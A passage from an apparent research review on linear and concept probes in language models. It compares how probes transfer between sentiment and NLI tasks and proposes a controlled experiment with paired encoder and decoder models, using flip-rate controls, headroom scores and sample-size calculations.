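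This result is encouraging for transfer from sentiment, but it is weak evidence about decoder-only models. GPT-J is the only decoder-only model of the six. CCS reached 61.7% on it without any transfer, while a probe trained with labels reached 78.1%. The main transfer results are for DeBERTa, an encoder, and two encoder-decoder models, UnifiedQA and T0. Burns and colleagues had already fine-tuned DeBERTa on MNLI, and T0's training had covered nine of the ten datasets. Good transfer between sentiment and NLI in these models could partly come from that training. The average also doesn't show how well the Amazon probe did on NLI.

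A second concern is what CCS finds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. However, any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair gives a loss of zero. One such property is whether the answer word matches the tone of the passage, which always picks the correct answer for film reviews but would be useless for entailment. Tone alone is unlikely to explain the results in Burns and colleagues' models, since the Amazon probe kept its average accuracy across very different tasks. It would still be worth ruling out in a study limited to sentiment and NLI.

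### Detecting wrong answers to sentiment and NLI questions

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant here because they trained probes with labels and used only decoder-only models. They let Mistral and Llama models answer questions freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark. The ten datasets were IMDB, MNLI, Winobias and Winogrande (both about what a pronoun refers to), arithmetic problems, TriviaQA, questions about film casts, Natural Questions with context, and HotpotQA with and without context.

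The probes worked best on the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. This supports the suspicion that LACOAT read Llama-2's vectors too early.

Orgad and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The next table compares the probe on the last answer token, trained and tested on the same dataset, with the team's logit baseline, which uses only the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer.

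| Model | IMDB, probe | IMDB, logits | MNLI, probe | MNLI, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Within a task, the probes did almost as well on MNLI as on sentiment. Between tasks, most scores were above 0.5, but they rarely exceeded the logit baseline for the target dataset. The clearest exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills, such as MNLI and the two pronoun datasets, or three datasets of factual questions. Between tasks that need different skills, as with sentiment, transferred probes matched the baseline or did worse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models encode several distinct notions of truth.

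But their baseline is much harder to beat on sentiment than on NLI. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe transferred from MNLI to IMDB would fail with an AUC of 0.80, because the baseline reaches 0.87, while a probe transferred from IMDB to MNLI would succeed with 0.60. The measure also counts a reversed signal as transfer, since it reports the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. Scores therefore can't fall below 0.5, and a score slightly above 0.5 means little.

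The prompts also differed, as only the IMDB prompt included a worked example. Without one, the models didn't use the allowed labels. For each pair of datasets, the team used the layer and token that worked best for the target, so the probe may have been trained where the source task's signal was weaker.

The high scores within MNLI may arise because a probe on the answer token can easily tell which label the model gave, and models are often more reliable with some labels than with others. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" half the time and is right in 90% of those cases, and otherwise answers "entailment" and is right in 30%. A probe that uses only the label would have an AUC of 0.81, even though it could not distinguish right from wrong answers with the same label. It would be useless on film reviews, where those labels never occur.

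One result for Mistral-7B suggests that this may happen. On MNLI, the average log-probability of the answer tokens had an AUC of 0.93, while the average probability of the same tokens had an AUC of 0.02. Two measures of confidence in the same tokens should not rank answers in nearly opposite orders, so the scores may depend on which label the answer contains or how many tokens it has. Comparing right and wrong answers that have the same label would remove the problem.

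### Why linear probes work at all

All these methods assume that the model encodes a feature along a straight line. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give an architectural reason for this. A decoder-only model computes its next-token scores with a linear map, and the information that an attention head copies between tokens also passes through one. Such a map reads a feature from the vector $\mathbf{h}(c)$ of any context $c$ as

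$$o(c)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(c),$$

with the same weights $\mathbf{w}$ every time. Anything at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$ has no effect on the output, so the usable information must lie along one fixed direction, or in a fixed subspace if there are several outputs.

Much of this follows from the assumption, since the theorem covers only features that a linear map can already read in every context. The accompanying experiment is more informative. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division, replacing its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. Linear structure still appeared with some random seeds. They contrast their explanation with that of Jiang and colleagues (2024), who attribute linear structure to next-token training and gradient descent. The experiment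 suggests that training alone doesn't guarantee linear structure, though it covers only one small artificial task.

If the architectural explanation is right, linear probes are better justified in a decoder-only model's last layer than in RoBERTa, whose standard classification head includes a nonlinear layer. They are less justified in the middle layers, which also contain nonlinear components. There, a model could encode the relation between a premise and a hypothesis in a form that no linear probe can read, and make it linear only near the output.

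The theory also doesn't predict transfer. In the last layer, the choice between "positive" and "negative" depends on one direction, the difference between those two words' output weights. The choice between "entailment" and "contradiction" depends on the direction for a different pair of words, and the two directions need not be similar. If the prompts ask for "yes" or "no" in both tasks, both use the same direction. A last-layer probe could then transfer perfectly by detecting which answer the model is about to give, even if the model had reached the two answers in unrelated ways.

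A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each vector from a few features drawn from a large set. A probe can take the strengths of these features as input instead of the vector's own numbers, which might seem a better basis for transfer.

In principle, this could steer a probe towards features that recur in many kinds of text. But Saurez and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines for probing. They also report that autoencoders trained without class labels learned features that align with the directions of class names such as "France". Both methods may pick up largely the same structure, which would explain why the extra step adds little. Autoencoders also had mixed results against VQLC, so there is no reason there to expect a consistent gain.

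### When a probe fails on a new task

A small example shows how a probe can fail although the model has a feature that would work for both tasks. Suppose the first coordinate $t$ is 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, in reviews and in NLI alike. The second coordinate $c$ is 3 or −3. In the reviews it always has the same sign as $t$, but in NLI it is unrelated to correctness. The difference between the average vectors for correct and incorrect reviews gives a probe with the score

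$$s=t+3c .$$

On NLI, $3c$ is 9 or −9 and outweighs $t$, so the probe is right only half the time. A probe that used $t$ alone would have been right on both tasks.

If the model instead used one coordinate for reviews and the other for NLI, the transfer would fail in the same way, so the failure doesn't show which case is true. Training a probe on both tasks together doesn't show this either, because if each task's coordinate is always zero on the other task, the probe $s=t+c$ handles both by adding two unrelated features. The probe would also have to succeed on a third task before one could conclude that the feature is general.

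One of the sentiment results shows poor transfer caused by the probe. In Pythia-1.4B, the linear probe and DAS used the same artificial reviews, but the probe's direction flipped 16.8% of the predictions on SST, while the DAS direction flipped 53.5%. DAS could hardly have done so well if the model had no feature common to the two sets of reviews. However, the test measures how well a direction changes predictions, and the probe may have been better at reading sentiment than at changing it. Tigges and colleagues also warn that DAS can overfit and push vectors outside their normal range.

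Burns and colleagues' results suggest that dataset-specific cues were not the main limit on CCS. Training on all ten datasets together raised GPT-J's average accuracy only from 61.7% to 62.1%. If each probe had mainly learned a cue from its own dataset, joint training should have changed accuracy more, unless the joint probe combined the cues.

The transfer scores don't establish Orgad and colleagues' conclusion that the models have several mechanisms for truthfulness, because a probe that had learned which labels are reliable would also fail on a new task. The transfer between MNLI and the pronoun datasets is more informative. The pronoun datasets don't share MNLI's labels, so reading the label can't easily explain the transfer, and the models probably use some of the same features for these tasks.

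Successful transfer can also mislead. Negation words are common in MNLI's contradictions and probably make a sentiment probe score a text as more negative. The probe could then separate contradictions from entailments better than chance without detecting any relation between the sentences. Running it on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, would show how much of its success comes from these words.

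## An experiment that would separate task from architecture

Published results don't establish whether concept methods do worse on NLI because it requires inference, or whether they do worse on Llama because of its architecture, since other factors also changed. NLI adds a second text, and the decoder-only models differed from the encoders in size, training data and the use of prompts. Enough published models, datasets and controls now exist to vary these factors separately. This section proposes an experiment that combines these resources, but its outcome is unknown.

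### Encoders and decoders trained alike

The experiment needs an encoder and a decoder-only model that are otherwise the same. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs, called the Ettin suite, at six sizes: 17, 32, 68, 150 and 400 million parameters, and 1 billion. Both models in a pair have the same number of layers, vector length and training data, and nearly the same training recipe. They differ in the direction of attention and in the training objective, since the encoder learned to predict masked tokens and the decoder learned to predict the next token.

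Both halves of the suite are competitive with similar models. The 1B decoder averaged 59.0 on ten generative tasks, against 56.6 for Llama 3.2 1B. The 150M encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, a collection of classification tasks that includes SST-2 and MNLI, against 88.4 for ModernBERT, the encoder whose recipe the team followed.

The team also converted each model by training it further with the other objective, for 50 billion tokens after an original run of up to 2 trillion. (The 1B models had about a third as much data in both stages.) This gives four models per size, with these accuracies on MNLI after fine-tuning:

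| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder made from decoder | Decoder made from encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| 32M | 83.4% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| 68M | 87.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| 150M | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| 400M | 91.3% | 88.2% | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| 1B | 91.8% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 90.5% |

The encoder beats the decoder of the same size by 1.9 to 3.6 points, and Weller and colleagues stress that conversion doesn't close this gap. In the last two columns, the decoder that started as an encoder does better at every size than the encoder that started as a decoder. How a model spent most of its training therefore seems to matter more for MNLI than the direction of its attention at the end, though a longer conversion might change that. The two conversions also differed in method, since the decoders learned a version of masked prediction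 adapted to their earlier training. Hugging Face's *Ettin Suite* (2025) mentions this as a possible reason why the converted encoders generate text poorly.

Using these pairs removes differences in size, shape, data and most of the training recipe. It doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of the training objective, although the converted models help with that. The two models in a pair also get different amounts of training signal from the same data, because a decoder learns from every token it reads and an encoder learns only from the masked ones, which were 30% of the total for most of the training.

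### Four tasks and two ways of asking

Sentiment and NLI differ both in the number of texts and in the need for inference, so the design adds a task with two texts and no inference. The model reads two film reviews and decides which is more positive. If $s(x)$ is the sentiment of review $x$, the label depends on

$$s(x_1)-s(x_2).$$

The model has to read both reviews, but each contributes to the answer separately, and a list of positive and negative words would explain most answers. As far as possible, each review should be the more positive one in half of its pairs, so that neither review predicts the answer by itself. Existing sentence-pair tasks are less suitable. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes two of them, QQP and MRPC, as tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing, which amounts to entailment in both directions.

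For NLI, half the examples would come from MNLI and half from NLI-XY, where context monotonicity and the lexical relation determine the label. Let $m$ be 1 for an upward context and −1 for a downward one. Let $r$ be 1 if the hypothesis has the broader word, −1 if it has the narrower one, and 0 if the words are unrelated. The premise entails the hypothesis exactly when

$$m\,r=1.$$

The review task and NLI-XY each have two known features that determine the answer, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. In the review task, the model can subtract one feature from the other, while in NLI-XY it must use one to decide whether to reverse the other.

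All four tasks would have two labels, because flip rates for two labels and for sixteen are hard to compare. For POS, the model would decide whether a word that can be either a noun or a verb is used as one or the other in a given sentence. The word would be repeated after the sentence so that a decoder processes the whole sentence before labeling the word.

| Task | Texts | What the label depends on | Encoder, fine-tuned | Decoder, fine-tuned | Encoder, prompted | Decoder, prompted |
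|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS: noun or verb? | 1 | One word in its context | Tested | – | – | – |
| Sentiment: positive or negative? | 1 | Mostly separate words | Tested | – | – | Tested |
| Which review is more positive? | 2 | A difference between two texts | – | – | – | – |
| NLI: entailed or not? | 2 | How the two texts relate | Tested | – | – | – |

"Tested" marks the four of sixteen cells for which Yu and colleagues published concept results, though they used unpaired models and sometimes more labels. Only the sentiment row has results for both architectures, but the method also differs between them, with one fine-tuned and the other prompted.

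An encoder can also answer prompts, by filling in a masked word. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) trained ModernBERT on instructions to do this and reports strong zero-shot classification for a model of its size. Both Ettin models could go through the same instruction training, without examples of the four tasks. (Their original training data already included a little from FLAN, an instruction collection that covers NLI and sentiment, but both models saw it.) Each answer should be a single token, so that the vector at the masked position or the last prompt token determines it completely.

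Every cell should use the same concept method, with the same number of readout vectors and clusters and no ordinary words mixed in. Paired models have the same number of layers, so researchers can compare them layer by layer and use separate examples to choose the layer for the main test.

### Whether the model can do the task

If a model is guessing, its concepts can't explain how it makes inferences. Fine-tuned Ettin models do well on MNLI, but small prompted models may not. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that a base model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 34.3% on SNLI, which is about chance, so all of the ability the paper measured came from fine-tuning.

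Larger decoder-only models can do NLI from a prompt, to varying degrees. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on MNLI with up to 15 worked examples in the prompt. In their best settings, Llama 3.2 3B reached 50.4%, Llama 3.1 8B 68.9%, Mistral 7B 72.2%, Phi-4-mini 80.7% and Gemma 2 9B 80.9%. A fine-tuned Ettin encoder with 32 million parameters scores higher than all of them. The five models are fairly old and small, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest current models, but they are similar to the models that interpretability researchers usually study.

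The results also depended on the prompt. Phi-4-mini did very badly with five or fewer examples, and with one example its predictions collapsed to a single label. The fixed question, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?", also reads like a yes-or-no question, although the options were three labels. A single wording is therefore a poor test of ability. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) used nine prompts and reported the average and the spread, which would suit this experiment too.

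A good score on one dataset also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review, finds that fine-tuned models generally match people on new examples from the same corpus but do much worse than people on inferences that require broad knowledge. In the study with the 0.8B model, a version fine-tuned on SNLI scored only 28.5% on the first part of ANLI, a set of examples written to mislead models. Researchers would therefore have to test the models on the examples they intend to use. This is especially important for NLI-XY, because encoders trained only on MNLI were hardly better than chance on it.

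One workable rule is to include only models that reach at least 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and that give neither label for more than 60% of a balanced set. If the small prompted models fail, their cells stay empty. The effect of prompting would then have to be measured by comparing prompted and fine-tuned versions of a larger model, such as Gemma 2 9B.

Even among models that pass, encoders will probably be more accurate than decoders of the same size. The suite also allows a comparison between models of different sizes but similar accuracy. The 32M encoder scores 83.4% on MNLI and the 68M decoder 83.9%, while the 150M encoder scores 89.2% and the 1B decoder 89.9%. If encoders and decoders differ in the same way in both comparisons, neither size nor accuracy is a likely explanation.

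### A control that pushes equally hard

The main measure is how often intervening on a concept flips the label, minus how often a control of equal strength does. The random vectors in the first LACOAT test were too weak to serve as this control, and random directions are also too weak in other models. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which covers 472 combinations of concepts and models, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation of that concept 2,552 times as much as removing the median random direction. This ratio mainly reflects how little effect removing a random direction has.

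To make the strengths equal, researchers can move every readout vector by the same distance. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_C$ be the average of the concept's vectors, $\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ the average of all readout vectors for the task, and $\sigma$ the typical distance of a vector from $\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$. The intervention is

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert},\qquad \mathbf{u}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_C-\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}},$$

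where $\rho$ sets the strength. Subtracting $\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ removes whatever all the vectors have in common, so the test no longer just shrinks the vector. Measuring the distance in units of $\sigma$ matters because one model's vectors may be much more spread out than another's. The control uses the same formula with a different $\mathbf{u}$.

One possible control is a random direction. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could locate a concept vector that researchers had added to their activations. When the researchers instead added random directions of matched strength, the models gave the right position in 0% to 6.71% of trials. The strength of the added vector therefore doesn't explain the results with concept vectors, but most random directions may still miss everything the model uses. A stricter control is the difference between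 the averages of two random sets of readout vectors, because it lies among the directions in which real inputs vary.

Neither control shows that the particular concept matters, rather than just its label. To test this, $\mathbf{u}$ should come from another concept with the same predicted label. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) made a similar comparison. It reversed the signs of the vector dimensions linked to a different concept, excluding those the two concepts shared, and found no more effect than from reversing random dimensions. Reversing the concept's own dimensions lowered the scores of its words by 5 to 24 logits. The proposed experiment should keep the shared dimensions, because it tests whether the concept has any effect beyond that of its label.

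A control intervention that changes no labels should still affect the model's output in some other way. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a fitted direction reduced a behaviour called derailing from 21 of 50 answers to 9, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 19. Removing the random direction still changed the wording of 42 answers, so the control wasn't inert. With one-word answers, researchers could check for a change in label probabilities instead.

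### Probe scores between a floor and a ceiling

Flip rates measure use. To compare what the models encode, the experiment also needs probes, but 93% on POS and 80% on NLI are not comparable scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The distance between the two is the headroom. With accuracies $A$, the share of it that a probe recovers is

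$$U=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

A rough example for ordinary POS tagging uses a floor of 89%, the score Tenney and colleagues obtained before BERT used any context, and an assumed ceiling of 98%. A probe that scores 93% recovers 44% of the headroom between them. For MNLI, the floor is 63%, from Hassid and colleagues' model in which each token attended only to itself, and the ceiling is 91.8%, from the largest Ettin encoder. A probe that scores 80% recovers 59% of that headroom. The MNLI probe has the lower score but recovers more of the information beyond the simple cues.

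Garg applied the idea to several well-known results. Probes can predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama-2's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier given only short word sequences from the conversation reaches 92% to 98%. Probes for whether a statement is true transferred between datasets much better than the text-only classifier did. When trained on statements comparing numbers and tested on translations, the probes reached 97%, while the text-only classifier was at chance.

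The measure is also useful when the inputs change. In a small transformer trained on a statistical task, a probe's score (the share of variance explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered went from 78% to 82%. The new data contained less of the information, and the model extracted about the same proportion of it as before.

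For NLI, one could compute one floor from the words of the hypothesis, a second from the words of both sentences, and a third from pairs of words across them. A probe that beats only the first has probably found word cues. The ceiling is harder to estimate, and Garg warns that underestimating it makes the probe look better than it is. If the true MNLI ceiling were 95% rather than 91.8%, the 59% in the example would drop to 53%.

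At the readout position, both models have access to the whole input, so they share a ceiling. At earlier positions, a decoder has less context, as *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) also points out, so each model needs its own ceiling.

For POS, the English Web Treebank supplies labelled sentences. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used it to train linear probes on frozen Pythia models. The training and test data should share no words, to rule out memorisation.

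### How many examples each cell needs

Suppose that a concept flips 10% of labels in one cell and 15% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each cell needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.10(1-0.10)+0.15(1-0.15)\bigr]}{(0.15-0.10)^2}\approx 680$$

examples. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. With 50 examples per cell, the difference would amount to two or three labels.

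The test should use only examples that both models in a pair label correctly. If each model is right 85% of the time, at least 70% of the examples qualify, so starting with about 1,000 leaves at least 700. Using the same examples for both models can reduce the number needed. McNemar's test, which *From Behavior to Mechanism* also used, compares two conditions using the examples on which they disagree. If every label that flips in the model with fewer flips also flips in the other, about 155 examples are enough. If the flips are unrelated, the number is again close to 700. Comparisons between tasks don't get this reduction because the examples differ.

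The central question is whether the drop from one task to another is larger in decoders than in encoders. Writing $E$ for the flip rate minus that of the control, the quantity to estimate is

$$(E_{\text{reviews}}-E_{\text{NLI}})_{\text{decoder}}-(E_{\text{reviews}}-E_{\text{NLI}})_{\text{encoder}},$$

where "reviews" is the task with two reviews. This involves four cells, and the uncertainties add up. If three of the rates are 10% and one is 15%, detecting the difference takes about 1,250 examples per cell, and somewhat more if the controls also flip many labels. Sixteen cells then need about 20,000 examples per model size, which is little work for models this small.

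Testing more examples makes the result more certain only for the two models in the pair. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that on sentences with expressions such as "let alone" and "much less", Ettin's 400M encoder averaged 92.5 and its 1B encoder only 76.6. Because single models can vary this much, one pair is too few for a claim about architecture. The probability that all six pairs would differ in the same direction by chance is $2\times(1/2)^6$, or about 3%. If the smallest models can't do the tasks, only five pairs remain and the probability rises to about 6%.

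### What the results would mean

| Flip rates above the control | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models: high for sentiment and for two reviews, low for NLI | The need for inference |
| Both models: high for sentiment, low for two reviews and for NLI | Having two texts |
| Decoder lower than encoder by a similar amount on every task | Attention or training objective |
| Decoder lower than encoder only when there are two texts | One-way attention on text pairs |
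| Fine-tuned models alike, both prompted models lower | Prompting |
| No task above the control in either model | The method finds no concepts that matter |

The earlier results make the fifth pattern seem the most likely, but flip rates varied so widely among prompted decoder-only models that prompting probably won't explain everything.

If the decoder had lower rates on every task, the converted models could help to find the cause. One-way attention would be the likely cause if a decoder made from an encoder behaved like other decoders, but its earlier training would be the better explanation if it still behaved like an encoder. For a gap that appeared only on tasks with two texts, researchers could repeat the first text after the second. The tokens of the repeated text can draw on both texts, so the gap should shrink if one-way attention caused it.

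If the probes recover the same share of the headroom in both models but the concepts flip fewer labels in the decoder, the decoder may encode the information without using it at that layer, or the clusters may have missed the direction it uses. NLI-XY can help distinguish these explanations. Changing the lexical relation in a sentence pair should change the model's answer, and copying the readout vector from the edited pair into the original should then have the same effect. If the copied vector changes the answer and the concept doesn't, the concept method has missed something in that vector that affects the answer.

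Similar flip rates would be harder to interpret than different ones, because a test that is too small could miss a real difference. A claim that the method transfers would therefore also need a narrow range of uncertainty, for example one that excludes differences of more than five points.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

The largest Ettin models have a billion parameters, fewer than any of the decoder-only models in Yu and colleagues' concept tests and far fewer than the leading systems. Any trend across the six Ettin sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, would be weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. No comparable encoders exist at that scale, so there may be no direct way to test the effect of architecture in the largest models.

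The design also covers only inferences that a model makes in one step, without writing anything before its answer. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) studied longer chains, using artificial puzzles that require applying up to 11 rules in sequence. After fine-tuning on puzzles with up to seven steps, BERT-base got 71% right and Qwen3-1.7B got 73%. When random characters replaced ordinary words, BERT-base got 61% and Qwen3-1.7B got 53%. The fine-tuned models' average accuracy fell from about 90% on the shortest chains to chance (50%) on the longest. Roy and colleagues conclude that encoders generalise better, but BERT and Qwen3 differ in size and training data as well as architecture.

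GPT-5, which reasons in text before it answers, solved all of the puzzles in both versions. Such a model may work out the relation between premise and hypothesis over hundreds of generated tokens. A concept read from the last prompt token would then come before most of the reasoning, and removing it might have no lasting effect because the model could derive the same information again.
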